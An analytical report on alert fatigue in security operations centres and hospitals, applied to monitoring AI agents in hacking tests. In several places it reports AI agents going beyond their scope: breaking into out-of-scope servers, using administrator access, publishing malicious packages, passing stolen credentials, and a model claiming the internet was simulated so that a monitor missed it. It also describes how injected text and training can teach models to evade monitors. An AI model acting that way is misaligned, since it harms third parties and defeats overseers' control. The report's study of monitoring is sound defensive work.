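Corporate security teams face much the same problem as people who monitor hacking tests, because they receive thousands of alerts and few concern real harm. In two breaches that outside investigators examined closely, security software raised correct alerts days or weeks before the damage, but nobody dealt with them in time. The investigators blamed understaffing, a lack of expertise and unclear responsibility, not fatigue. Tools that reduce the number of alerts can help, but some also discard alerts about real attacks.

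### One alert from sensor to closure

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and tries to contain them. An organisation may staff its own centre or hire an outside provider. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in the UK. The seven centres handled alerts in a similar way.

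Suppose a sensor on an accountant's laptop detects a program reading the passwords saved in the browser. The sensor sends an alert to a central system, which also collects activity logs from the rest of the organisation. A rule in that system links the alert to a connection the laptop made to an unfamiliar address a minute later. The system merges the two into one alert, ranks it as high priority and puts it in a queue.

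A first-line analyst opens the alert and follows a playbook, a written list of steps for that kind of alert. She checks who uses the laptop, what else was running on it, and whether anyone had announced a change. If the IT department is moving staff to a new password manager, which has to read the old passwords, she closes the alert as harmless. If she finds no such explanation, she escalates it to an incident responder, who disconnects the laptop and checks whether an intruder has reached other machines.

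When an analyst closes an alert, she should record why, because engineers use past decisions to adjust detection rules. These records may be poor even when the decisions are good. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts often judged alerts correctly but struggled to justify their decisions.

Some centres judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick dismissals. But analysts at outside providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on nearly anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine. A lead analyst at one provider said the team had no authority to cut off a customer's connections, so that final step depended on someone at another company.

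### How many alerts, and how many are false

The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts at one centre that were false positives. Other answers varied widely. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and two disagreed.

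The number of alerts varied just as much. Nine of the 20 respondents received fewer than 5,000 a day, while some at large organisations received more than 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts shared 100,000 alerts, each would have to judge one about every six seconds through an eight-hour shift. Analysts don't work at that pace, so software must merge or discard most alerts before a person sees them.

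In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a security operations centre at a US supercomputing facility, covering four years between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 alerts a day. The facility recorded 11 successful attacks in the same period, roughly one for every ten million alerts. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a single attack can set off many alerts and the records can't include undiscovered attacks.

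*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) states that analysts spend more than half of their time reviewing false alerts. This figure deserves caution because four of the six researchers work for Broadcom, which sells security software, and the paper presents a tool for filtering alerts.

Kokulu and colleagues reported in an interview study that some practitioners don't consider false positives a serious problem. This puzzled Alahmadi and colleagues, whose own respondents complained about false positives in a later study. The difference seems to arise partly because people mean different things by the term.

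### Correct alerts on harmless activity

Some alerts on harmless activity misidentify what happened. One company in the interviews sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Other alerts are accurate, but the organisation has a good reason for the activity that the tool doesn't account for. Analysts call these benign triggers. For example, a rule that reports outdated versions of Java is correct every time, but many companies keep old versions for business reasons. Most of the analyst's 99% were benign triggers.

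Analysts distinguish the two kinds of alert because they need different remedies. An engineer can reduce the furniture alerts by writing a more exact rule, but such a rule would report the old Java versions just as often, since they really are there. To dismiss that alert, an analyst needs to know who decided to keep the old version and on which machines.

A permitted attack is a benign trigger too. If a sensor reports that an agent is guessing passwords on a practice server, the report is correct, and a more accurate sensor would still raise the alert. The closest parallel in the interviews came from a centre that saw a flood of unusual network traffic. The analysts asked the networking team, who sat next to them and knew nothing about it. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling either team. The sensor had worked properly, and a short notice would have made the investigation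 unnecessary.

A judgement that an alert is benign can also be wrong or go out of date. An attacker can still exploit an old version of Java after a company has accepted the risk. OpenAI's responders seem to have been too quick to judge the port sweep of 27 June benign.

Yang and colleagues add a category for attack attempts, meaning real attacks that fail. Any organisation on the internet constantly receives these from strangers and can ignore most of them. An AI developer can't dismiss failed attacks by its own agents as readily, because an agent that fails to reach a stranger's server is probably still running and may try another way, as OpenAI's agents did on the rebuilt package server.

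### Capita: 58 hours to answer one alert

In March 2023, attackers stole records on about 6.7 million people from Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include running pension schemes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes how Capita's security operations centre handled the first alert.

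At 07:52 on 22 March, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's software raised an alert at 08:00. The alert was in plain English, identified the computer, used phrases such as "Privilege Escalation", and pointed to the relevant playbook. Capita aimed to respond within an hour to 95% of alerts at this level, its second highest. At about 08:50, the system sent the security operations centre another notice about the missed target.

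By 12:21 the attackers were using an administrator's account. The centre isolated the computer at 18:07 on 24 March, about 58 hours after the alert, when the attackers no longer needed it. They began copying data on 29 March and released ransomware on 31 March. The ICO concluded that a response within four hours would probably have prevented the theft.

Capita told the regulator that the centre had been dealing with far more alerts than usual, which was partly true. In the first three weeks of March, daily alerts were about 22% above their earlier average, and alerts at this level had doubled. But Capita had been answering fewer than 30% of them on time since November, and its record was worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. No alert at the highest level was open when this one arrived.

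The ICO put more weight on staffing. Capita often had one analyst per shift, where three would have been typical for a company of its size. Capita's managers knew the centre was performing badly and, two months before the attack, approved a plan to improve it. The regulator also criticised the software's configuration. The software did not raise the alert to the highest level when it detected Qakbot and Cobalt Strike, tools that attackers often use before releasing ransomware, and it could not isolate a computer automatically.

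The regulator was right to reject a sudden surge as the explanation, but volume may still have contributed, because a lone analyst can fall behind on an ordinary day's alerts. The relevant measure is the number of alerts per analyst. A backlog is also different from alert fatigue. The ICO's figures measure how late the responses were, not how carefully analysts made them, so they can't settle whether fatigue made things worse. Either fewer alerts or a second analyst would have shortened the queue, and Capita has since doubled the number of analysts it employs.

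### Ireland's health service: alerts without an owner

On 14 May 2021, ransomware disabled computers across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, eight weeks after the attackers got in. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, found several correct alerts from those weeks.

On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and another common attack tool on the first infected computer. Staff had set the software to report threats without blocking them. On 7 May it detected Cobalt Strike on six servers, and on several more in the following days. The HSE noticed these alerts only when an outside security company emailed about them on 12 and 13 May. Staff then ran scans and asked colleagues to restart the servers, but did not declare an incident or call in specialists.

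According to PwC, staff lacked the expertise to see what the alerts meant, and the HSE had no process to guide its response. It had no security operations centre to investigate alerts, and no single person was responsible for cybersecurity. The HSE had about 15 staff in security roles for more than 70,000 devices. PwC does not blame the number of alerts for the poor response.

Some other organisations on or near the same network did better against the same attackers that week. One hospital called in specialists on 12 May, reset 4,500 passwords and escaped the ransomware. Ireland's Department of Health also brought in specialists, who installed new detection software that protected most of its systems. But when a second hospital asked its security supplier whether it should worry about Cobalt Strike alerts, the supplier said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the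 threat. The ransomware struck that hospital four days later.

These organisations differed in their tools as well as their decisions, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that expert help mattered more than the number of alerts. Capita's case was nearly the reverse. It had a security operations centre, a playbook and a clear alert, but too few people to act on it.

Researchers also cite the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target, where a team in Bangalore escalated a malware alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, presents this as an example of the danger of real alerts getting lost among irrelevant ones. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the Minneapolis team might have been sceptical of the alert. Fatigue or distrust is a plausible explanation, but it's a guess about what the team was thinking.

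### Quieter rules and grouped alerts

An evaluation of a tool that removes alerts should report how many real attacks those alerts would have revealed. This number is hard to get in a real company because nobody has a list of the attacks that went undiscovered. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a large technology company, based on Google's published descriptions of its systems, and planting 26 types of attack. The simulation logs everything a defender could want, so a real company would probably get worse results.

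The simplest remedy is to improve or retire noisy rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to write detection rules, reports evidence that vague rules cause analysts much unnecessary work. It also repeats the criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with excess alerts after bad rules have produced them.

In Canale's simulation, ordinary rules detected 69% of attacks and raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Canale then had the software learn which people and machines triggered which rules during 12 hours of normal activity, and suppress those combinations. False alarms fell to 62 a day and detection to 60%. Most security teams would accept that trade, but tuning also eliminated two-thirds of the detections of new types of attack, and a developer testing a new model has particular reason to worry about those.

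This method could fail badly in a hacking test, where attacks are normal activity, so the software would learn to ignore port scans whatever their target. Testers would have to suppress alerts for particular targets instead.

Grouping combines several weak signals about the same person or machine into one alert. In one of Canale's designs, each person or machine has a risk score r between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w changes the score to

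$$r_{\text{new}} = 1-(1-r)(1-w), \quad \text{where} \quad w = \frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

Here s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day its rule triggers. A signal's weight falls as f rises. If two signals each score 0.6 and their rules trigger once a day, each has a weight of about 0.55, and together they raise the risk from 0 to about 0.79, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If their rules trigger 90 times a day, each has a weight of only 0.06, and the risk reaches 0.12, too low for an alert.

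When Canale applied this method to the tuned rules, false alarms fell from 62 a day to 11, and detection rose from 60% to 63%. A version that also spread risk between connected people and machines detected 71% of attacks, with 19 false alarms a day. It did especially well on attacks that moved between several parts of the company.

Grouping can miss slow attacks because the risk score halves every six hours. If the two rare signals in the example came 12 hours apart, the score would reach only about 0.61, too low to trigger an alert. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours, so a developer would do better to let the score build up over the whole run.

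Results from a real company look even better. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined the output of several detectors at an enterprise with more than 50,000 employees, and detected all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. But the 592 would not include an attack that every analyst had missed. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat such a test. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) found that research in this field relies too heavily on private data.

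### Ranking alerts by what led to them

Two identical alerts can have different causes. A program that copies a password file is less worrying if the nightly backup started it than if an email attachment did. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that traces the chain of programs, files and connections around each alert, scores how unusual the chain is for that organisation, and lists the most unusual alerts first.

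*NODOZE* (2019) consistently ranked true alerts above false ones in a test on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America. The paper estimates that a cutoff score would remove 84% of false alarms and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. Its abstract doesn't say how many true alerts the cutoff would remove. If every true alert had outranked every false one, a cutoff could have removed all the false alarms, so either some scores overlapped or the cutoff included a deliberate safety margin. Because the test covered only 364 alerts, even a cutoff that lost no true alerts in it could easily miss a rare attack later.

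Tracing histories can also take more than a minute per alert, according to Oliver and colleagues, while large security products raise tens of millions of alerts a day. At one minute each, ten million alerts would keep about 7,000 computers busy around the clock. Their own tool groups similar alerts by a faster method. Speed would matter less in agent tests, because the imagined monitor would raise only about 1,415 alerts across all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs.

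*NODOZE* ranks alerts by how unusual the chain of events behind them is. An agent's transcript already contains much of the history that *NODOZE* has to reconstruct. But an unusual chain of events isn't necessarily out of scope, so ranking alerts by how far the agent had strayed from the systems listed in its scope would be more useful.

### Language models as first-line analysts

In Canale's simulation, a language model received each grouped alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. If the model judged the alert harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert. The model dismissed about 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks.

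If the same model screened the imagined monitor's alerts on Anthropic's runs, it would cut the false alarms from 1,410 to 141 and the reviewer's work from about 470 hours to 48. But only three or four of the 5.4 break-ins the monitor flagged would reach the reviewer. Precision would rise from 0.4% to between 2% and 3%, so nearly all the remaining alerts would still be false. Screening is worthwhile only if the reviewer would otherwise miss even more break-ins through haste or exhaustion.

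Attackers can make the losses worse. When Canale put innocent explanations into text that an attacker could control, the model closed more of the alerts on real attacks. Mythos 5's claims that the internet was simulated had a similar effect on Anthropic's offline monitor. Further training didn't reliably help. When Canale trained a small model by rewarding correct decisions, it became worse at unfamiliar attacks in all six attempts, closing 43% to 86% of the alerts on them, compared with 36% before.

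The best results came from limiting what the model could decide. In the final design, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if it was at least 90% confident. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts through the fixed rules. The model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. The whole system found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day.

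Zero losses out of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 14% (95% confidence interval). When Canale ran three new simulations, the model closed four attacks. The system also found only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it.

| Remedy | Effect on false alarms | Effect on attacks | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing noisy rules | From 4,310 to 62 a day | Detection fell from 69% to 60%, and by two-thirds on new types | Simulated company |
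| Grouping weak signals, added to the tuned rules | From 62 to 11 a day | Detection rose from 60% to 63% | Simulated company |
| Combining several detectors | Two left | None of 592 known attacks lost | One real company |
| Ranking by causal history | Estimated 84% fewer | True alerts ranked higher, no count of losses in the abstract | 364 alerts at one company |
| Language model closes alerts freely | 90% fewer | 31% to 44% of attacks lost | Simulated company |
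| Language model limited by fixed rules | 5.8 a day left | None of 25 lost, then four in new simulations | Simulated company |

Human attention limited every system that Canale tried. When the simulated company grew tenfold but analysts could still tolerate only ten false alarms a day, detection fell by half. A developer that runs ten times as many agents with the same reviewers should expect a similar drop.

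### When the defender also runs the attacker

The lesson from security operations centres that applies most directly is that analysts need to know what the organisation has authorised, and sensor data doesn't show this. AI developers are better placed to provide this information because they set the scope of the agent's task themselves. An analyst at an outside provider may have to use public sources to find out which days a customer's staff work.

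Developers also have a better record of the attack than security analysts do, because the transcript records what the agent did. Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, because analysts had to piece together what the intruder had done. Anthropic identified its first three incidents within two days of starting to look, although the search missed a fourth.

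The biggest difference is that a developer can stop the attacker, while a company can only shut the intruder out of its own systems, which may hurt the company too. When the HSE disconnected its network to contain the ransomware, doctors and nurses had to go back to pen and paper. Fear of such disruption is one reason security teams distrust automatic responses. Target's security software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. AISI, by comparison, ended every run within an hour of its alert, and the main loss was test results.

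A needless stop therefore usually does much less harm in an agent test than in a hospital or a bank, so developers can stop runs on weaker evidence. They still need to know which runs to stop, as OpenAI's slow response on 19 July showed. Stopping a run also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as publishing a malicious package or passing stolen credentials to other agents.

A developer's incentives can be worse than a security team's, however. A security operations centre protects the organisation that pays for it, but when an agent leaves its test environment, the victim is usually somebody else. The developer may first hear of the attack from that victim, and may find it easier to believe that the problem lies elsewhere. Ireland's health service, the HSE, made this mistake on 13 May 2021, the day before ransomware struck it. A hospital had warned it of suspicious activity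 coming from the HSE's servers, and HSE staff concluded that the hospital was attacking them.

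## Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospital researchers have counted millions of alarms and filmed nurses to time their responses. Very few of the alarms needed any action. In one study, nurses took longer to reach patients whose monitors had recently raised many unneeded alarms, but a larger study at the same hospital found no such link. Hospitals have cut alarms sharply, in one case by 89%, but there is little evidence that this has made patients safer.

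### True alarms that need no action

A bedside monitor uses electrodes and other sensors to track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. According to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), its alarms go off when a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds (for example, a heart rate above 130 beats a minute), when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when the equipment has a fault, such as a loose electrode. For the most serious conditions the monitor beeps until somebody silences it, and for the least serious it only displays a message.

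In hospital research, a false alarm usually means one that gets the patient's condition wrong. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a signal that looks like a deadly heart rhythm. But many correct alarms need no action either. The heart may slip into ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in its lower chambers, and recover by itself a few seconds later, so a nurse who runs to the bed finds nothing to treat. Security analysts call the equivalent in their field a benign trigger.

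Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages. The 381,560 audible alarms amounted to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, because that person's heart signal was too faint on most of the electrodes for the software to read reliably. Even without that patient, about 80% or more of the alarms were false.

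Few of the correct alarms called for treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, of which 502 were correct. One patient had 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. So about 1 in 300 tachycardia alarms called for treatment, close to the 1 in 260 expected from the imagined monitor on Anthropic's runs. Ignoring the alarms would still have been dangerous, because all 12 episodes were life-threatening and five of the six patients who had them died.

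*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) used video to check alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms were correct, but only 13% needed action. On an ordinary ward, 39% were correct and 1% needed action. Perfect sensors would therefore have removed only about a quarter of the alarms in intensive care.

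### Deaths after missed alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued the warning *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* in 2013. Between January 2009 and June 2012, hospitals and other providers reported 98 alarm-related events to the commission, and 80 of the patients died. The warning describes a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury. His monitor raised alarms as his heart rate climbed and his blood oxygen fell, but staff did not respond until an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

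The Joint Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. It does count other factors, and an event could have several. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarms in 36 events. In 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, in 25 the alarms were not audible everywhere, and in 21 the settings were wrong. Fatigue may have contributed to some of these, since a nurse tired of the noise might switch an alarm off. But it can't explain an alarm that was never installed, a problem that resembles the missing monitors in the AI incidents.

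Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using the reports to draw conclusions about how often the events happen. The 80 deaths are good evidence that missed alarms can kill, but we can't tell from them how many of the misses were due to fatigue.

Investigators have occasionally blamed alarm fatigue for individual deaths. Drew and colleagues cite a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and the federal agency that investigated took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. That is plausible, but the staff may instead have been too far away to hear the alarms.

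### Filming nurses as they respond

To test for fatigue more directly, Bonafide and colleagues placed up to six cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared these times with the number of unneeded alarms that the same patient's monitor had raised in the previous two hours.

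| Unneeded alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

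In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold as unneeded alarms accumulated. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but in the group with the most unneeded alarms, staff took nearly an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of the alarms. Tracking only the median on that ward would have missed these delays. This group was small in both settings, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

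Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse with several demanding patients hears more alarms and has less time to answer them. Rational discounting could also produce the pattern, because after 80 alarms that meant nothing, the next one from that patient probably means nothing too.

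The same team then ran a larger study that could adjust for several factors at once. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the study covered 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video on one unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, or about 1 in 235. This time, the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

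Other factors did affect how quickly nurses responded. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes overall, but 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Nurses took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient, compared with 10.6 if they had several. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 if not. They were also slower when a family member was in the room, perhaps because the relative could call for help.

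The nurses answered alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, so they evidently had a good idea of which alarms mattered. Most of the slow responses were to alarms that turned out to be unimportant. The researchers suggest that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening, which is close to rational discounting.

This result weakens the case for alert fatigue but does not refute it. Nurses responded more slowly with each hour of their shift, possibly because of general tiredness, unfinished tasks or alarms from more than two hours earlier. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, which could reflect better judgement or learned distrust of alarms. The larger study also left out intensive care, where the earlier one had found the clearest slowdown.

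Observational studies can't fully separate these explanations because the alarms aren't assigned at random. A child whose monitor raises 80 unneeded alarms may be restless, unusually ill or connected to a badly adjusted monitor, and each could affect how quickly a nurse comes. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured. A stronger study would randomly assign similar patients to wide or narrow alarm limits, then time nurses' responses to an identical test alarm. Even then, nurses who had heard fewer unneeded alarms might respond faster because their alarms were more often right. To isolate fatigue, researchers would also have to check whether nurses in the noisy group had become worse at telling serious alarms from trivial ones.

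*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and finds no good evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. The effect of additional alarms can be small. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, two of which had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after a median of 132 seconds. If the reported trend is linear, doubling the number of alarms in the two busier departments would add about one second to the high-severity time and about 25 seconds to the low-severity time. Staff seem to have kept up with the serious alarms by letting the others wait, though confirming an alarm does not mean that they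 examined the patient.

### Drug warnings and the cost of repetition

Electronic health records warn clinicians when a prescription could interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. They also remind clinicians about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated why. They examined about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013.

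How often clinicians accepted reminders did not depend on how many patients or visits they had in a year. However, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept only about 10% after two more were added to each visit. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen that reminder for the same patient that year. For each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, acceptance fell by 10%.

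The finding about workload is weaker than it looks because a yearly total doesn't show how busy clinicians were when each alert appeared, which is what the workload explanation depends on. The study also compared clinicians with one another, so some of the differences could come from their patients. For instance, clinicians whose patients triggered more drug warnings unexpectedly accepted more reminders.

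The 30% and 10% figures apply to reminders, not to drug warnings. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so that rate had almost no room to fall. Repetition seemed to have a similar-sized effect on drug warnings, but after adjustment the effect could have been due to chance.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by tracking six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians had become habituated to them, acceptance should have started high and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they might have stopped paying attention to reminders in general long before the new ones appeared.

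Clinicians who dismissed a drug warning the first time dismissed 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Those who accepted it the first time still dismissed 58% of the repeats. Many of these dismissals may have been right, because a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Nobody checked the individual decisions, so the study can't show how many dismissals put a patient at risk.

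Bad timing may also contribute. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. The reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study usually appeared at that moment.

### Reducing the number of alarms

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to change the default settings. After its study, UCSF silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a rhythm of 50 to 100 beats a minute that starts in the heart's lower chambers. According to guidelines, this rhythm needs no treatment. The alarm had sounded 4,361 times during the study month. About 95% of those alarms were false, and none accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Drew and colleagues expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

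Boston Medical Center went much further on a unit with telemetry, which monitors patients' hearts from a central station. In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, Whalen and colleagues (2014) found that many of the unit's audible alarms were warnings that stopped by themselves, so nurses could ignore them. The team widened the limits for heart rate, silenced the less important warnings and moved others to the highest level, where the alarm sounds until someone responds. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, a reduction of 89%.

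The Boston team also moved accelerated ventricular rhythm to the highest alarm level, the opposite of UCSF's choice. Drew and colleagues object that staff shouldn't have to put up with a loud alarm for a harmless rhythm, and they are probably right about this one. But both hospitals eliminated an alarm that nurses hear and routinely ignore.

Another option is to delay the alarm in case the problem passes. At a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of old recordings that found lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%.

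The right delay depends on the condition. For ventricular tachycardia, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the correct alarms at UCSF and kept all 12 that required treatment. A 30-second delay would also have kept those 12, but all 12 were for cardiac arrests, so each alarm would have sounded half a minute into an emergency.

Staff can also set limits for each patient. One UCSF patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat with an average rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have prevented most of them by raising the limit to 150 and silencing the repeated alarms about the irregular rhythm. Drew and colleagues want monitors to suggest such changes, and a return to the default once treatment has worked.

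Lehet, Lopez and colleagues tried something similar by sending messages to nurses' phones. Between August and December 2021, nurses on four telemetry units received a message when a patient's alarms exceeded the unit's average, so that they could adjust the limits. Alarms sounded for significantly less time in total.

### Whether patients benefit

Boston Medical Center reported that emergency calls for resuscitation fell by half during its project and that no patient was harmed by a missed cardiac event. The results are encouraging, but the project compared one unit with its own past, and resuscitations are rare enough that the number could have halved by chance. The analysis of longer delays that Drew and colleagues cite did not measure patient outcomes.

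Harm is easy to miss in a short project. During the month-long study at UCSF, six patients had tachycardia that needed treatment. If new alarm settings caused nurses to miss the emergency in one in five such patients, the chance that all six would still get help would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A hospital could therefore use the dangerous settings for a month, see no missed emergencies and conclude that the settings were safe.

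*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of alarms in intensive care, describes how excessive or badly managed alarms can put patients at risk, even though monitors are meant to make them safer. Patients would plausibly benefit from fewer alarms, but researchers often don't check whether they do. A review of alarms in children's care, summarised in IVTeam's *Alarm management study in pediatrics*, found 37 studies of acceptable quality. Only 12 considered patient outcomes, and seven reported how clinicians responded to alarms.

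Hospitals can be fairly confident that they know how to reduce alarms, but there is much weaker evidence that doing so saves lives. Quieter wards do help patients sleep and waste less of nurses' time. But the hospital evidence does not prove that reducing alerts would help AI developers miss fewer attacks.

### What carries over to agent tests

Before asking reviewers to be more careful, developers can remove alerts that need no action, as the hospitals did. They should not choose which to remove based only on which alerts have led to action in the past, because a type of alert may never have mattered before the first real break-in. UCSF had medical guidelines to justify silencing alarms for a heart rhythm. The nearest equivalent for a developer is the test's scope, which can justify silencing alerts on attacks against listed targets. All other alerts should either require a response or go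 into a log without interrupting anyone, much as the Boston team rearranged its alarms.

Developers should also check whether one task produces a large share of the alerts, like the patient who produced 45% of the alarms. If one badly configured task causes most of the alerts, fixing it will help more than adjusting the monitor for every run.

Filtering out repeated alerts requires more caution in a hacking test than in a doctor's office, because an agent may be doing something worse by the second alert, while a drug interaction is the same at every prescription renewal. OpenAI's responders decided on 27 June that a port sweep could continue, and the agents went on using their administrator access for another week. If software had merged any later alerts into that closed case, nobody would have been prompted to look again.

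Response times are worth measuring in both settings, and the Philadelphia studies show how. Developers could record when an alert appeared, when a reviewer opened the transcript and when the reviewer made a decision. They should report the slowest responses as well as the median, because only the slow responses revealed a problem on the Philadelphia ward. They should also report response times for real incidents separately, because the overall median can be misleading. The nurses' median was 10.4 minutes, but they reached the important alarms in under a minute.

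Adding monitors can make responses worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies of wearable monitors, and staff sometimes deliberately disabled the alarms. AI developers extending their monitoring after the 2026 incidents could have the same problem.

Delaying alerts is much less suitable for monitoring agents than for monitoring patients. When a heart returns to its normal rhythm, the danger has often passed, but an agent that spends five seconds on a stranger's server may already have copied the passwords. Patients also don't try to stay within a monitor's limits, while an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles might learn to keep each connection shorter than the delay.

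Nurses can often settle an alarm by looking at the patient, while a reviewer may have to read hundreds of actions to be as certain. But a patient can get worse before anyone responds to an alarm, whereas a developer can have the monitor pause a run until somebody has read the transcript. If the reviewer then takes ten minutes to respond, the test runs ten minutes longer and nobody outside it is at risk in the meantime. If the monitor only sends a notification, the agent can keep attacking for those ten minutes, and a slow response becomes as dangerous as it is on a ward.

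## From alert to decision

An alert prevents harm only if a person or software stops the agent in time. If pausing a run does little harm and a break-in does a lot, a team should pause even when more than 99% of its alerts are false. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all moved towards stopping runs sooner since the summer of 2026. But needless stops do harm too, and the people they affect will want to relax the rules.

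### Where an alert can get lost

Suppose an agent is attacking Harrow Freight, the fictional company, in an overnight test. At 03:10 it tries to log in to a server whose address isn't in the scope.

The first response can be automatic, with a live monitor blocking the login attempt before it leaves the sandbox. This requires a rule that software can apply without judgement, such as a list of permitted addresses, and a monitor that the agent's traffic can't bypass. A block alone may achieve little, because the agent can try another route, as Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's replays. During training, a model that scores better when it evades the monitor may learn to do so. Anthropic therefore trains with a modified version of its live classifier, designed not to encourage evasion.

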